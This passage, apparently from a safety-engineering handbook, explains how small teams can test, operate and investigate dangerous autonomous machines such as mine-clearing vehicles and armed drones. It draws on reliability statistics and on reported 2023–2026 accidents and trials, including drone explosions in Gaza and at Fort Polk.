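When every test run succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 runs without a failure, a team can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

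| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Days at 20 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 |

At 200 working days a year, 1,500 days is seven and a half years. The hazard analysis assumed that a computer fault starts the flail on 1 debris clearing in 10,000. The vehicle will do only 6,000 clearings in its working life. Even if a fault never starts the flail in that time, the team could conclude only that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, which isn't enough to tell whether its assumption was right.

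A machine can also pass a test at 95 per cent confidence by luck. If 20 teams each had a machine that failed 1 time in 100, about one of them would still get through 300 runs without a failure.

If one of *n* runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the team needs about 475 runs to make the claim that 300 runs without a failure would have supported. The team also has to decide the number of runs in advance, because if it keeps testing until the record looks good, it will usually get a good record.

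In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to a common target for flight-control software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until its first failure would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, while recognising that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

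Driverless cars face the same limit. American drivers in 2018 had about one death per 90 million miles. To show that it was no worse, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars are slightly safer takes far more miles, because a small difference only appears after many deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years.

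Their conclusion is out of date in one respect, because a rich company can now reach totals of this size. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had reported more than 100 million miles without a driver by late 2025. But it did this largely by carrying passengers, so much of the evidence came after people had begun to rely on the cars.

A small team can avoid part of the problem by testing parts instead of the whole machine. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. They considered this little help for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, but the lock on the flail gets only six uses a day. A motor on a workbench could turn the switch every ten seconds and complete 3,000 trials in a little over eight hours. If the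 lock holds every time, the team has good evidence for the 1 in 1,000 it assumed, at least for a clean, dry lock, and should then repeat the trials with a lock full of mud.

The team can multiply the mechanical lock's failure rate by the computer's only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli doubted that experiments could ever establish this for separately written programs, because simultaneous failures would be too rare to observe. It is therefore better to pair a computer with a mechanical lock than with a second computer.

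### Why the count starts again

Three hundred clean runs are evidence about one version of the machine under one set of conditions. If the team changes either, it may have to do all three hundred again.

Butler and Finelli treat each repair as producing a new program. In one experiment they discuss, a program still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. They showed that extrapolating from such results to predict reliability after the next few repairs doesn't avoid the testing. On the trend in that experiment, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

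Frequent updates limit how low a failure rate a team can demonstrate. A team that makes 100 test runs a week and updates its software every Monday can claim a failure rate no better than about 1 in 34 for the version it is using. A unit that retrains its drones every night, as Hegseth wanted, and manages 20 test runs before the next retraining can claim no better than about 1 in 7. This is a strong reason to keep the parts that protect people separate from the parts that change. If the lock and the run-time monitor stay the same, their test records still count after the route planner is updated.

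The team needs a rule for deciding which test records remain valid after a change. A sensible rule is to cancel the count for every protection that uses the changed part. For example, new software for the satellite receiver cancels the count for the fence monitor, but a new map display doesn't cancel any counts. If nobody can work out what a change affects, the team cancels every count.

Moving a vehicle to a new site can change its failure rate as much as new software can, because the rate depends on the background as well as the detector. A person-detector that has worked 300 times on dry grass may fail in front of red soil, where a technician's orange jacket no longer stands out.

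The same reasoning applies to conditions at the old site. If a tenth of the vehicle's work is at dusk and the team spreads its 300 runs in proportion, only 30 runs test the detector at dusk. Thirty runs without a failure show a failure rate below 1 in 10, which is poor protection for a technician working then. The team can make more runs at dusk or stop work before sunset. Stopping before sunset is cheaper and doesn't require estimating the failure rate at dusk.

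At a new site, the team needs to repeat only some of the stages. It should measure the stopping distance again, test the detector against the local background at several times of day, and begin with another month of limited use.

### Range safety

Full-energy tests need an area where the machine can fail completely without reaching anyone. Test ranges set an exclusion zone, have an independent way to end the flight, and calculate the harm that could still occur.

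An exclusion zone must be large enough that the machine stays inside it after the crew decides to stop it. A drone flying at 15 metres a second lands up to 68 metres ahead if its motors stop at a height of 100 metres. If an observer needs 2 seconds to react and the signal takes another 0.5 seconds, the drone covers 37.5 metres more. The line at which the crew cuts the power must therefore be at least 106 metres inside the edge of the zone, and farther in a tailwind. Without a way to cut the power, a drone with 20 minutes of battery could travel 18 kilometres, and few teams could clear an area that large.

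The device that cuts the power is a flight termination system. Like the mine-clearing vehicle's radio stop, it should be independent of the main software and battery, and on a range it should end the flight automatically a few seconds after losing its signal. Where American space-launch rules call for a highly reliable system, they require a design reliability of 99.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating that by testing the whole system would take 3,000 trials without a failure, by the rule of 3 ÷ *n*, so engineers rely heavily on analysis and on tests of individual components.

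Someone other than the test leader should hold the switch. The leader may have spent two years on the prototype and will want to give it another few seconds. A written rule such as "if it crosses the line, cut the power" helps, because the person with the switch then doesn't have to win an argument first.

The remaining danger to the public is the number of expected casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries averaged over many flights:

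expected casualties = chance of losing control × chance that termination fails × people per square metre × area the wreck would hit

Suppose a team has flown its drone 30 times without losing control, so it can't yet claim better than 1 in 10. Its termination system has worked in all 300 trials on the bench, which supports 1 in 100. Farmland around the range has 50 people per square kilometre, or 0.00005 per square metre, and the wreck would injure anyone within 20 square metres. To be cautious, the team assumes that the drone leaves the range every time it loses control and termination fails, and that nobody is indoors:

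expected casualties = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.000001, or one in a million per flight

| Where the drone comes down | With termination | Without termination |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland, 50 people per km² | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A town, 5,000 people per km² | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Spectators, one per 10 m² | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 |

The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most 0.0001 expected public casualties per commercial space launch. A flight over farmland without termination would just meet this limit, but test drones fly much more often than rockets. At 20 flights a day, 200 days a year, the risk adds up to 0.4 expected casualties a year. A team should add up the risk over its whole programme before comparing itself with a launch site.

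As with the flail's lock, multiplying the first two chances is valid only if no single fault, such as a shared battery going flat, can cause both failures.

A start-up without a test range can often find another site for a day, such as a quarry, a disused airfield or a harvested field whose owner agrees to keep people out. Flying lower and slower also shrinks the area it needs. Testing a live munition requires a far larger zone because of the fragments, and a failed test can leave the munition armed on the ground, so a unit should test one only on an official range with explosives specialists present.

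### Testing with more money

The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California operates the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. In September 2023, software that had learned partly by trial and error flew it in mock dogfights against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that the two aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The programme began with defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to head-on attacks. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, though DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

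According to DARPA, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 7, so the record proves little about the software's reliability. The programme is a good model because trained people could take over at any time, so nobody had to rely on that record for their safety. But a failure that developed too quickly for those people could have killed them, so a team whose machine doesn't need anyone aboard should keep its safety operator outside, with a way to stop the machine.

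An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot on board to take over if a test flight goes wrong. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, a prototype jet that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force to accompany crewed fighters, crashed shortly after take-off at a company-owned airport in the California desert. General Atomics' first account, *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), reported no injuries and claimed that safeguards had "worked as intended". Its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), published on 21 May, attributed the crash, which destroyed the aircraft, to an autopilot that miscalculated the jet's weight and centre of gravity. The company had corrected the software, and technical authorities endorsed the changes after a joint review with the Air Force.

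The claim about safeguards is fair but incomplete. Flying an unproven aircraft from a desert airport with nobody aboard limited the damage to financial loss, but the more than nine million flight hours logged by the company's other uncrewed aircraft did not prevent the fault. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) attributes it to a new autopilot that the company had developed for this prototype. Hours flown with older software are poor evidence about new software, even when the same experienced engineers wrote both.

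A simple check might have helped, such as weighing the aircraft and cancelling takeoff if the autopilot's figure did not match. General Atomics has not publicly explained how the autopilot got the weight wrong, and if the error arose only once the jet was moving, scales would have missed it. Still, scales are much cheaper than a drone, so a smaller team should compare its software's basic assumptions with a physical measurement before each first flight.

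The US Navy's tests of drone boats had less separation between people and machines. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a test off California the previous month. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat hit the stalled one from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave before the collision. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

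In the earlier, more dangerous accident, a support boat with a captain aboard was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment, so this explanation has only one source.

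If it is right, testing each company's product separately would not have been enough, because the fault was in how the products worked together. A test programme should look for such faults in its second stage, when the real boat is tied to a dock with its propulsion disconnected and both sets of software running. The test crews could also have reduced the harm without finding the fault. A boat under tow needs no engine power, so they could have locked out the engine, as a technician locks out a flail. When one boat in a group stops unexpectedly, all the others should stop until someone knows why.

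### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist published a claim that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a Ukrainian field trial about two years earlier. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, made the claim at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the article, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

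The evidence does not fully support the article's headline, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) reports only that the drones may have killed people. Nobody has published video of the attacks, and people inferred the results from what they saw later, on a battlefield where artillery or another drone could have killed the same men. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the number of dead at two and adds "if true", as does УНІАН, a Ukrainian news agency that relays a report from Ars Technica.

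Kokhanovskyy may also have a commercial reason to present the technology as effective. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that he now works on automatic interception of Russian attack drones, and that Ukrainian rules still require a person to confirm such an attack. An officer who was not involved in the trial said his own unit uses no fully autonomous drones. The claim could still be true, since the technology existed and anyone who wanted to keep the trial quiet would have had little reason to publish proof.

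Even if every detail is right, the trial shows almost nothing about safety. Ten runs without a wrong attack would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of wrong attacks is below about 26 per cent. The organisers could not count even ten, because without video nobody knows what each drone attacked, or whether it attacked anything. And if everyone in the area was an enemy soldier, a drone that could not tell a soldier from a farmer would have produced the same result, because there was no wrong person to attack.

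A safety trial would test whether the drones avoid attacking the wrong targets. A unit could fly them without munitions over a range with mock-ups of ambulances, its own vehicles and people in civilian clothes, record every choice, and count the errors. Three hundred encounters with mock civilians and no errors would show an error rate below 1 in 100 for those mock-ups in that weather. That is much more than anyone learned near Bakhmut, but it would still be far from enough for use near a village.

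### What AI developers claim for their models

Two of the largest AI developers addressed autonomous weapons in February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over how it could use their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on reliability. He also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic unless the company removed its restrictions.

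A supplier that risks losing a contract by admitting its product isn't good enough for the customer deserves some credence. But Amodei gave no test results, and he was writing about the large general models of early 2026. Most targeting drones use much smaller image-recognition programs, which need their own tests. Later models may do better, but a higher score on a general benchmark would not show how often they mistake an ambulance for a truck.

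In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI announced that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but made no claim about reliability. It also said it would supply its models only from its own cloud servers, not for installation on devices such as drones. The contract language it published is narrower, barring the technology from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it.

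OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. This is true of a drone with no radio, but a drone with a working link could in principle receive instructions from a distant server. The company's other safeguards, which include its own staff and software that checks how the military uses the models, would have to catch that case.

The contract also cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires any AI in such a system to be rigorously tested in realistic environments before deployment. It sets no maximum failure rate and no number of test runs, so whoever writes the test plan will have to choose both, preferably before testing begins.

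## Daily handling, crashed machines and accident investigation

People who prepare, repair or put away a dangerous machine usually believe it is off. A crew therefore needs a fixed daily order of work, a separate rule for machines that have crashed, and a habit of investigating small accidents. In two accidents reported in 2026, one in Gaza and one in Louisiana, an explosive went off while soldiers were handling a small drone that had crashed or developed a fault.

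### The order of the day

The Department of Defense's rule that a machine counts as unsafe until the crew has verified a safe state largely determines the order of work. For the mine-clearing vehicle, a day could go like this:

1. Check the vehicle's state. The technician confirms that the flail's power switch is off and padlocked, and reads the previous crew's notes for faults that nobody has fixed.
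2. Clear the area. The operator counts everyone out of the exclusion zone by name, because silence after a shout of "all clear?" proves little.
3. Energise last. The technician unlocks the switch, turns it on and walks out. The operator sends the start command only after counting the technician out as well.
4. Run. The first movement is a slow test of the stop. After that, the operator writes down anything unexpected, even if it lasts only a second.
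5. Make safe. The operator stops the tracks and then the flail. Once the chains hang still, the technician turns the switch off and padlocks it.
6. Verify. With everyone clear again, the operator tries to start the flail, and nothing should happen.
7. Store. The crew locks the vehicle away, keeps the keys somewhere else, and hangs a tag on it that lists any fault.

A drone crew can follow the same order, with arming as the last step.

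With six debris clearings a day, the crew has to make the vehicle safe and verify it seven times, counting the evening. By the fifth time, the verification will seem like a waste of two minutes. If someone calls the crew away between steps 5 and 6, they may also come back believing they have already verified the vehicle. To prevent this, the crew can go back to step 1 after any interruption or change of crew. The technician can also hang a red tag on the flail at the start of step 5 and remove it only after step 6, so that a newcomer can see that the check is unfinished.

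### When the display shows "off"

The word "off" on a screen can mean that the operator sent the command, that the vehicle's computer received it, or that a sensor measured no power in the flail's circuit. Only the sensor reading is evidence about the flail itself, and the sensor may be broken. At Three Mile Island, the light for the relief valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, and the valve was still open.

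Verification therefore means getting evidence that doesn't depend on the display or the command. The technician can look at the switch's position, watch the chains, or measure the voltage with a meter. The meter may be faulty too, so electricians test it on a live circuit before and after the measurement.

How far a crew can trust the display depends on what has just happened to the machine. Suppose the display always shows "off" when the machine really is off, but also shows it for some machines that are live:

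chance that "off" is wrong = (live × missed) ÷ (live × missed + not live)

Here "live" is the share of machines that still have power at that point, "not live" is the share without power, and "missed" is the share of live machines that the display shows as off. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Live | Missed | Chance that "off" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a normal shutdown | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
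| After a crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |
| After a crash, with an independent second check that misses 1 live machine in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

The display is much less reliable after a crash because more machines are live and the crash may have broken the sensor or the radio link. People learn to trust the display over hundreds of normal shutdowns, so they will trust it far too much after a crash.

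A second check greatly reduces the risk, and for a flail the team can add a third by trying to start it from a distance. A crew can't test an explosive that way, because a live charge would explode. A soldier also can't see from outside whether a damaged safety device still works. After an armed drone crashes, the crew should record its state as "unknown", treat it as live, and leave it to bomb disposal specialists.

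### The drone that fell inside the post

Nadav Kali, 24, and Ofek Moalem, 23, were Israeli reservists at an army post near Beit Hanoun in the northern Gaza Strip. On 24 September 2026 they were operating small explosive drones called Atalef, Hebrew for "bat". The first drone reached its target. The second crashed inside the post as it took off, according to the army's preliminary inquiry, reported in The Times of Israel's *Two reservists killed in IDF drone explosion accident during operations in Gaza*. Several minutes later the two men went to the drone and picked it up, and it exploded and killed them.

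The Atalef weighs about a kilogram and can carry a warhead several times heavier than itself. Troops wanted a small, mobile weapon during the war, and an army unit had the first version ready within three months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF extends suspension of 'Atalef' loitering munition drones*. A person steers it through its camera, but it can also track a moving target. The army plans to make it autonomous.

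Accounts differ on how the drone came down. JNS's *Two IDF reservists killed in Gaza drone explosion*, which dates the accident to the Friday, reported that the drone unexpectedly turned back towards the troops. Army Radio later gave a more detailed account, which Israel National News relayed. In that version, the drone probably hit something as it lifted off, possibly an electric cable or a pole, and landed on a canopy inside the post. The operators realised it had fallen when they heard a noise and lost the camera picture. Turning back would suggest a fault in the drone's controls or radio link, while hitting a cable would suggest a badly chosen launch site. Army Radio's version fits the preliminary inquiry better.

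Army Radio also reported that the two men, both certified and experienced operators, first switched off the remote control. With the control off, the drone's safety mechanism is supposed to prevent the charge from exploding. Nobody called a bomb disposal team. The two men decided to carry the drone out of the post to protect the other soldiers, and it exploded as they carried it.

Nobody has explained publicly why the charge exploded. The Jerusalem Post, citing the broadcaster KAN, reported that the arming mechanism responds to movement and that shaking activates the charge. If both reports are right, carrying the drone could have supplied the movement, and the men's lives depended on a safety mechanism inside a drone that had just crashed. Switching off the control gave them no evidence about the drone's state. Investigators have also considered electronic interference by Hamas, but Ben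 Kimon (2026), in *IDF extends attack-drone freeze after explosion killed two reservists*, reported that the army thinks this unlikely because it has no indication that Hamas has the means.

The same drone model had malfunctioned before. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* cites a report by the Israeli news site N12 that Atalef drones had failed to detonate at least seven times, and that in 2025 three had exploded while soldiers were examining them. After several investigations, the army's Yahalom engineering unit issued safety guidelines instructing soldiers to call bomb disposal rather than approach or move a fallen drone.

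The rate of explosions is unknown, because nobody has published how many fallen drones soldiers examined without harm. Even if they had safely examined 297 besides the three that exploded, the rate would be 1 in 100, which is far too high for something a soldier carries in his arms.

### Move the people, not the drone

The reservists' decision was brave and easy to understand, since an unexploded charge was lying above other soldiers, but it is usually safer to move the people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people carry out a fallen drone, with a 1 in 20 chance of it exploding and killing both. The expected deaths are 2 × 0.05, or 0.1. Now suppose that 20 people take cover instead, the drone has a 1 in 100 chance of exploding by itself, and each person has a 1 in 100 chance of dying if it does. The expected deaths are then 20 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.002.

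The comparison changes if leaving the post is dangerous. If each of the 20 people has a 1 in 200 chance of being shot outside, leaving adds 0.1 expected deaths, and carrying the drone out no longer looks worse. A bomb disposal team may also take hours to arrive. An instruction to stay away is therefore hard to follow in a small post unless somebody has prepared for it.

Most of the preparation needs few resources and has to happen before the launch. The crew can set the drone down outside the walls and return to cover before launching it, with no cable, pole or person under the first part of its path. If it fails on take-off, it falls on ground that everyone can avoid. Placing the drone outside exposes somebody to the enemy for a minute or so, which the crew has to weigh against the danger of a failed launch among their own people. They should also choose a shelter inside the post in advance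 and find out how to reach bomb disposal and how long it takes to come.

Unarmed machines need a crash rule too, but their own crews can usually carry it out. A damaged battery may catch fire some time after the crash, and a rotor may restart if the radio reconnects. The crew should keep everyone back, wait for the period the battery's maker recommends, approach with a barrier or a long tool, and disconnect the battery before lifting anything. If the mine-clearing vehicle breaks down halfway along a lane, the crew shouldn't walk to it until somebody has cleared a path.

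### A blast on a workbench

CBS News' *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards* describes an internal memorandum from March about the second accident, an explosion at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. A soldier of the 3rd Special Forces Group was trying to find a fault in a small drone with an explosive device attached. The device went off inside the building as he tried to disconnect it. He was the only person hurt, with a concussion and cuts to his arm and face, and he soon returned to duty. Photographs show a damaged drone and scattered equipment on a table in a cluttered workspace.

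The device was a cartridge that imitates the noise and flash of combat in training exercises. The memorandum rated it a medium-level hazard because it can throw dangerous fragments and ignite by accident. People may handle it casually because it is an imitation weapon. It also had no full material release confirming that it was safe to use.

The memorandum's writer, a civilian explosives-safety specialist at Fort Polk with more than 20 years' experience, thought that static electricity or radio energy might have set off the cartridge. A badly secured relay may have let current flow through the drone's carbon-fibre frame. This is only a suspicion, but if it is correct, electricity reached the device by a route the soldier had no reason to consider.

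More broadly, the specialist believed the Pentagon was in such a rush to deal with the threat from drones that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored", and that this would lead to more accidents. He sent the memorandum to the safety director of the Army's Special Operations Command. Colonel Allie Scott, speaking for the command, confirmed the memorandum was authentic but told CBS News that the specialist's comments appeared to be opinion and not based in fact.

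Scott has a point about the broad claim, because one accident can't show what is happening across the department. But somebody did connect a live device to a faulty drone and work on it indoors by hand, and the photographs of the table are evidence of that. The command could have rejected the general criticism and still changed how soldiers look for faults.

It is better to keep live devices out of the workshop altogether than to remove the explosive before looking for a fault, because removing it was the step that injured this soldier. The crew looks for faults with an inert dummy of the same weight fitted, then fits the live device outdoors as the last step, using an approved procedure. If the drone develops a fault after that, the crew does not troubleshoot it but withdraws and calls a specialist, as it would for a crashed drone.

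| | Gaza | Fort Polk |
|---|---|---|
| Work near live energy | Two men carried a crashed drone with its charge attached | A soldier disconnected a device while looking for a fault |
| Evidence that it was safe | The remote control was off, but no report mentions a check of the drone itself | No report mentions a check, and the specialist suspected a stray current |
| Warning | An instruction not to approach existed beforehand | The specialist's warning came afterwards, and the command called it opinion |

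The Israeli army noticed the earlier explosions, investigated them and wrote a sensible instruction, but it did not change what happened at one post. At Fort Polk the process failed at an earlier stage, when the command publicly dismissed the warning. Its reply mentions no new instructions, although the command may have issued some privately.

### Preserving the evidence

After an accident, the crew should first make sure that nobody else can get hurt, then preserve the evidence. People often destroy evidence while trying to help. They restart the machine to see whether it still works, and the new log overwrites the old one, or they return a switch to its normal position before anyone has photographed it.

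Suppose the flail runs for a second beside the technician and nobody is hurt. Once the power is locked off, the team should photograph the switches, copy the logs from both the vehicle and the operator's controller, and record which software version was loaded. Everyone who saw the event should write an account before discussing it, because people who talk first tend to tell the same story. The team should also compare the clocks. If the vehicle's clock is 40 seconds slow, the flail will seem to have started before the operator sent the command, and the team may spend a week looking for the wrong fault.

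A useful log records each command sent, each command received, the machine's mode, and the measured state of the power, so that investigators can separate what a person ordered from what the machine did. After the Uber crash in Tempe, investigators could time the software's errors to a tenth of a second because the car had recorded them. In Gaza, the explosion probably destroyed much of the evidence inside the drone and killed the two people who knew most about it. An armed machine should therefore send its log to a recorder on the ground while it still has a link.

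### Grounding the fleet

Somebody also has to decide quickly which other machines to ground. Until the team knows the cause, it should ground every machine that any of the likely causes could affect. This can ground more machines than necessary at first, but the team can release some as it rules causes out.

The Israeli army was cautious at first. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *2 IDF reservists killed after drone malfunctions, explodes in Gaza* that it had suspended the model involved, while The Times of Israel reported that it had grounded all small drones that carry explosives, including those that drop explosives. Fabian reported in *IDF will set up expert panel to probe Gaza drone accident* that the chief of the Ground Forces had ordered a grounding of at least 48 hours. The army later extended the suspension to 4 October. Divisions could then fly again, subject to a fresh assessment,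 if they completed the required actions and reported doing so.

Allowing flights on a set date can be reasonable, even if nobody yet knows why the charge exploded. If nobody touches a fallen drone or launches one among people, an unexplained explosion will usually hurt no one. Troops in combat may also be in danger without the drones. But the army already had an instruction not to touch fallen drones, and it did not protect these two men.

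The chief of staff also ordered an expert team under a brigadier general from the Ground Forces to examine the accident and prevent similar ones. The team does not seem to have published any findings. About two weeks after the accident, Israel National News' *IDF concerns* (2026) still reported that the drone had turned back before it crashed, and gave no cause for the explosion.

### Cause and blame

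To find the cause of an accident, investigators need people to admit mistakes, but people who expect punishment have good reason not to. Organisations can deal with this by holding two inquiries. The first establishes what happened and how to prevent it from happening again. The second, if needed, decides whether anybody deserves punishment. It should have different staff and collect its own evidence instead of using what witnesses told the first.

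The US Army made a similar distinction after an Iranian drone killed six of its soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, although this was an enemy attack and not a mishap. An unnamed official quoted in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* said investigators had looked for facts and not for wrongdoing, which would have needed a different approach. The investigators recommended no disciplinary action.

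An inquiry that avoids blame can also protect the people in charge. Officers told the Associated Press that two generals had carried out the plan to use the port even though they knew it lacked defences against drones. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, complained to Congress and asked for an outside investigation because he did not think the military could investigate itself. Inquiries that avoid blame are most believable when their members don't work for anyone whose decisions they are examining. The Israeli team doesn't meet this standard, because its head comes from the branch whose commander decides when the drones may fly.

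Some conduct deserves punishment. Israel National News relayed a report that two soldiers in southern Lebanon injured themselves while removing gunpowder from live ammunition as a game. But investigators can blame disobedience too quickly. Accidents in the army killed 160 soldiers in three years, and the same article lists fatigue, lack of professionalism and failure to follow orders and basic safety procedures among the contributing factors. A failure to follow orders should be the starting point of an investigation. In the Gaza case, investigators should ask whether the two men had ever seen the instruction, whether bomb disposal could have reached them, and who decided that drones would take off from inside the post.

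### What a reporting threshold hides

The Army's Combat Readiness Center, its central authority for preventing accidents, did not investigate the Fort Polk blast. A spokesperson told CBS News that the center had received no request, and that an accident must reach a threshold for the cost of the damage, or involve a permanent injury or death. The cuts and concussion did not meet the injury criterion, and the drone was presumably too cheap to meet the cost threshold.

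A threshold like this is based on how an accident turned out, which depends partly on luck. If the soldier had been leaning closer, the same mistake with the same hazard might have blinded him, and the centre could then have investigated.

Suppose one accidental explosion in ten kills or permanently injures somebody. On average, nine lesser explosions will happen before the first serious one:

lesser explosions before the first serious one = (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 9

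All nine are warnings, but because of the threshold, the people best placed to see a pattern don't learn of any of them. A single unit can't see the pattern either. If 50 units fly the same drone and each has a 2 per cent chance of an accidental explosion in any month, the army will average about one a month. Each unit will have one roughly every four years and will probably put it down to bad luck.

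The cost part of the threshold suits cheap drones particularly poorly. One V-BAT crash can cost a million dollars, while a unit could lose a hundred $500 drones, one at a time, without any single loss appearing serious. Yet a $500 drone can carry enough explosive to kill its crew.

The Army's threshold is sensible because a central office can't send a team to every crash, and investigators would learn little from most crashes of cheap drones. Small accidents also don't always share causes with fatal ones. Reports of twisted ankles, for example, wouldn't help anyone predict an explosion. But reporting and investigating can have separate thresholds. A unit should report every event in which lethal energy escaped control or nearly did, whatever the damage. The central office can read all the reports and send investigators to a few, with a fixed rule that requires an investigation after, say,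 the third similar report.

For the team of eight, a near miss would include a flail that turns when it should be still, a person inside the exclusion zone, or a stop that takes longer than expected. A near-miss report needs only the date, what happened, what could have happened and what the machine was doing. People will stop filing reports if each one takes more than five minutes. They will also stop if nobody replies, so one person should read each report and tell the writer within a week what has changed, even if nothing has.

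### Whether the fix reached the users

Safety instructions can fail to reach the people they are meant to protect, or reach them in a form they can't follow. JNS reported that the reservists' brigade had been in the area only since 10 September, two weeks before the accident. Nobody has published whether the brigade received the guidelines on fallen drones. Army Radio called the men certified and experienced, so their qualifications may not have been the problem. Walla, an Israeli news site, described a wider problem behind the accident. It reported that the army had taken in thousands of drones during the war, and that some operators lacked sufficient certification and improvised dangerously in the field.

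The Israeli army's demand that divisions report on the required actions is a good start, but a headquarters can truthfully report that it forwarded a message even if nobody read it. It is better to ask the operators. An inspector could pick 30 at random and ask what they would do if an armed drone fell on the roof. If all 30 answer correctly, the rule of 3 ÷ *n* supports a claim that no more than about 1 operator in 10 would get it wrong. The inspector should then ask how they would call bomb disposal and where they would wait, because operators can know the rule without being able to carry it out.

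New crews need the same check when they arrive. Crews who never received the message could still read a printed card on the drone's case, and a design change would protect them even if they didn't. After a change to the flail's restart, for example, the team should inspect every vehicle it has built, including the one in storage, to confirm that the new software is installed.

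## Deciding whether the machine may run, with a small team

Before a dangerous machine runs, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers call this decision risk acceptance, and a named person should sign it. In a large defence programme, specialists examine the evidence first, and the official who signs may be several levels above the programme manager. In a team of eight, the person who decides is often the one who promised the customer a delivery date. The team can't afford the programme's review boards, but it can still keep the people who want the machine to run from making the decision.

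### Weapon-safety boards

The US Navy set up its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after a rocket went off by accident aboard the carrier *Forrestal* in 1967 and started a fire that killed 134 sailors. Such a board asks for the hazard analysis, test results for the fuze and the software, evidence that stray radio energy can't set off the weapon, and a procedure for making a dud safe. The last two would have been relevant to the explosions at Fort Polk and in Gaza.

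The Department of Defense issued a formal instruction requiring a joint review of weapons that several services might use. Hall, an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, described the process in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017). The organisation that wanted the weapon first had to judge whether the benefit justified the risk. The safety review began while officials were still comparing possible solutions, and the first round was supposed to finish before full engineering development. To earn a Weapon Safety Endorsement, a programme had to show how troops could safely store, handle, transport and use the weapon throughout its life. Starting early matters because a board that first sees a weapon a month before delivery can ask for little beyond added warnings.

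A board's main power is to withhold its endorsement or attach conditions to it. The programme then has to fix the problem or persuade a more senior official to accept the risk, which at least puts the disagreement on record.

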